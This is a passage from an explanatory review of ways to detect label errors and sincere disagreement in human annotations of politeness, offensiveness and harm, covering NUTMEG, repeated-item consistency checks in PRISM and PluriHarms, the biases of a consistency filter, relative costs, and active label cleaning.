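NUTMEG was also tested on real ratings of politeness and offensiveness from POPQUORN, which records annotators' gender, age, race and education. The paper trained a language model to predict each group's labels and compared the predictions with new annotators' labels. On politeness, training on NUTMEG's labels gave better predictions than training on the raw labels, MACE's labels or majority votes. On offensiveness, the task closer to safety, there was no significant difference.

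Ivey and colleagues suggest that people disagree about offensiveness as individuals rather than as members of these groups. For example, some annotators may find an encouraging remark offensive if it contains vulgar language. The test provides little evidence about very small groups, because it excluded any group that supplied 5% of the labels or less. No one asked the annotators whether the labels NUTMEG overruled were mistakes.

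### Comparing annotators with themselves

A consistency check compares an annotator's label with the same annotator's other labels, so someone who consistently holds an unusual view can pass it.

The most direct check is to have the same person label the same item more than once. In PRISM, a collection of chatbot conversations in which people scored the replies from 1 to 100, Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases where one person had scored the same reply to the same prompt at least 15 points apart. They judged 25 of these to be "non-attitudes", meaning that the person probably had no preference to express. In 14 cases, the person seemed to have formed a view on the spot. For example, one annotator scored a chatbot's neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 and later 54, perhaps because it looked balanced the first time and evasive the second.

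Four cases looked like careless reading. In one, an annotator gave a score of 47 to a reply that merely repeated the prompt, but scored the same reply 1 on another occasion. The researchers assigned these categories by reading the conversations, without asking the annotators. They examined only inconsistent cases, so the proportions do not apply to PRISM as a whole.

PluriHarms contains no repeated prompts, so Ghafouri and colleagues used embeddings to find similar ones. Unlike SimiFeat, this method compares a person's rating of a prompt with the same person's rating of a similar one. In the three pairs of prompts they considered equivalent, 17% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a similar request in different words.

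Even these pairs may not be fully equivalent. On average, people rated the first reactor prompt 15 points more harmful than the second, while the average ratings within each of the other two pairs differed by about a point or less. Some annotators may have seen a difference between the reactor prompts that the researchers did not.

### What the consistency filter measures

To score whole annotators, Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the PluriHarms prompts into themes such as self-harm and privacy. For each annotator $a$ and theme $t$ with at least five rated prompts, they calculated

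$$\text{inconsistency}_{a,t} = \frac{\text{variance of } a\text{'s ratings in theme } t}{\text{average variance of random sets of } a\text{'s ratings}}.$$

Each random set contains as many ratings as the theme. If an annotator's privacy ratings have a variance of 200 and random sets of that person's ratings have an average variance of 800, the ratio is 0.25. A ratio near 1 means the annotator's ratings vary about as much within the theme as across all themes.

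This ratio is a doubtful measure of consistency, because prompts on the same theme can deserve very different ratings. Suppose five prompts about self-harm range from a question about prevention to a request for methods. An annotator who rates all five at 90 has a ratio of 0. Another who rates them 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 to reflect the danger has a much higher ratio, but may be the more careful reader. PluriHarms includes prompts at every level of harm by design. The ratio therefore has the same weakness as an embedding that mainly reflects topic.

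The ratio also varies more between themes than between annotators. In Ghafouri and colleagues' statistical model, themes account for about half of the random variation in the ratio, and annotators for about a ninth.

They report that filtering out inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and moved mean ratings by 13.2 points. But 13.2 points is the gap between the mean ratings of the more consistent and less consistent halves of the annotators. Removing the less consistent half would move the overall mean by about half of that, or 6.6 points.

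The first figure is also hard to reproduce. In an appendix, the researchers repeatedly drew five annotators per prompt and took a majority vote. Drawing only from the more consistent half of annotators changed the verdict for 17 of the 150 prompts (11%), and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it for another 11. Together these are 28 prompts, or 18.7%, so the first figure may combine both tests. The researchers do not report how many verdicts would change after removing a random half, which matters because so many of the prompts are borderline.

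### Whom the filter removes

Less consistent annotators gave lower harm ratings, with a correlation of −0.65 between the ratio and the average rating. Filtering by the ratio would therefore mainly remove people who consider the prompts less harmful. Ghafouri and colleagues describe these judgments as permissive and unstable. But if the ratio partly measures how finely people distinguish between prompts on the same topic, the filter would remove sincere lenient views and make the dataset's harm ratings stricter.

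The paper's results suggest, but do not prove, that the filter would remove demographic groups at similar rates. Age, race, education, politics and other traits explained little or none of the inconsistency. The statistical model shows no clear sign that the filter would remove more men or liberals, which might have been expected because Li and colleagues had found that both groups gave somewhat lower harm ratings in the same dataset. If anything, women had slightly higher ratios than men.

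However, that model included only 97 annotators, which is too few to rule out effects on small groups. For LGBTQ annotators, the plausible range for the difference in the ratio is about −0.04 to 0.11, while a typical difference between annotators is 0.09. Ghafouri and colleagues concede that small effects are possible, but their data do not rule out larger ones. They recommend reviewing the annotators and items that fail a check before excluding any, and say that nobody yet knows whether filtering improves reward models.

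### What each approach requires

| | VariErr | NUTMEG | Consistency checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra data | Written reasons and a second round of judgments | Several labels per item, with annotators' identities and groups | Annotators' identities and repeated items |
| Cost | About 20 minutes of work per item | Five or more labels per item, and many more for small groups | About 5% more labels for a basic version |
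| What it judges | A single label | Each group's view and each annotator's competence | An annotator, or a repeated label |
| What it can miss | Mistakes the annotator still believes in | Sincere dissent within a group, and mistakes a group shares | Consistent misreadings, and slips on items that nobody repeats |

VariErr comes closest to testing for label errors directly, but its method takes far too long to use on a whole training set. At 20 minutes per item, Anthropic's 160,800 training pairs would take about 53,600 hours. NUTMEG can work with existing labels if a dataset has enough of them, but developers must collect and protect personal information about annotators. Ivey and colleagues mention grouping annotators by their labelling behaviour instead, but have not tested this.

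Repeating items is the cheapest option. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items before each repeat. They estimate that this adds $250 to the cost of a $5,000 project. They recommend 15 to 20 repeats per annotator, but that gives only a rough estimate of how consistent each annotator is. Someone who repeats the same label 80% of the time could easily score anywhere from 60% to 100% on 20 repeats.

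### Using flags to choose what to check

A neighbour vote takes almost no compute, so it could decide which items get this more expensive review. The 2021 paper *Active label cleaning for improved dataset quality under resource constraints* describes a general form of this approach. Its procedure ranks items by how likely their labels are to be wrong and how ambiguous the items are, sends the highest-ranked ones to annotators, and repeats the ranking until the budget runs out. In simulations, it corrected labels at a much lower cost than checking items at random.

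More false alarms are acceptable when people check a method's flags. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) treats error detection in photographs as a way to prioritise manual review and accepts loosely matching flags to miss fewer errors.

On Civil Comments, reading only the comments that Docta flagged would find suspected errors about twice as fast as reading at random, but it would miss nine tenths of them. Reviewers should therefore check some unflagged items too, especially where mistakes may be systematic. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), an audit of a dataset of 400,000 labelled documents, found that models trained on its labels learned the annotators' recurring mistakes and became confident in them. Confident learning could not detect these errors. *WhoSaidIt* (2026) offers a compromise for text. It re-annotated a sample in which a language model disagreed with the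 label on about twice as many items as it agreed on.

The developer's choice of annotators matters as much as their choice of items. *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (2025) sends each flagged label to several people as a short question, such as whether an object in a photograph is a human, and uses the spread of answers to decide whether the label was wrong. For harm labels, that could repeat the neighbour vote's mistake. Suppose a fifth of the labels on a topic are "harmful". New annotators would call the items harmful a fifth of the time whether the original labels were sincere minority judgments or misclicks.

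Asking the *original* annotators again can separate mistakes from disagreement. Suppose 20 people whose "harmful" labels the vote flagged see the same items a few weeks later. If the labels were misclicks and people still misclick a fifth of the time, about four will say "harmful" again. If the labels were sincere and people's views are stable, all 20 will. Even if only 68% repeated their choice, as in the small experiment with repeated comparisons, about 14 would. A developer could therefore usually tell from 20 repeats whether deleting the flagged labels on that topic would remove mostly mistakes or mostly opinions.

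For a dataset of 100,000 labels with 5% flagged, a developer could relabel all 5,000 flagged items and a random 1,000 of the others for 6% more labels. The developer could use the random sample to estimate how many errors the vote missed and to check how consistent the annotators are. Checking consistency on the flagged items alone would make annotators look less consistent than they are, because many of those items are hard to judge. Annotators should not know which items the vote flagged, since knowing could pressure them to change their answers.

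When annotators stand by a flagged label, the developer can ask them for a reason, as in VariErr. That would reveal some misreadings, such as judging the user's message instead of the chatbot's reply. If the original annotators are unavailable, the developer can ask new ones to explain their labels, and can recruit some from the groups the text concerns. Their reasons would show whether the flagged label can be defended, but not whether the original annotator had those reasons.

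The order of checking also affects minority judgments. Active label cleaning checks clear mistakes first and leaves ambiguous items until later, which corrects the most labels for the money. But if the budget runs out before the ambiguous items are checked, they keep a single label each. A developer who wants to know how people disagree about those items would have to reserve part of the budget for collecting more labels on them.
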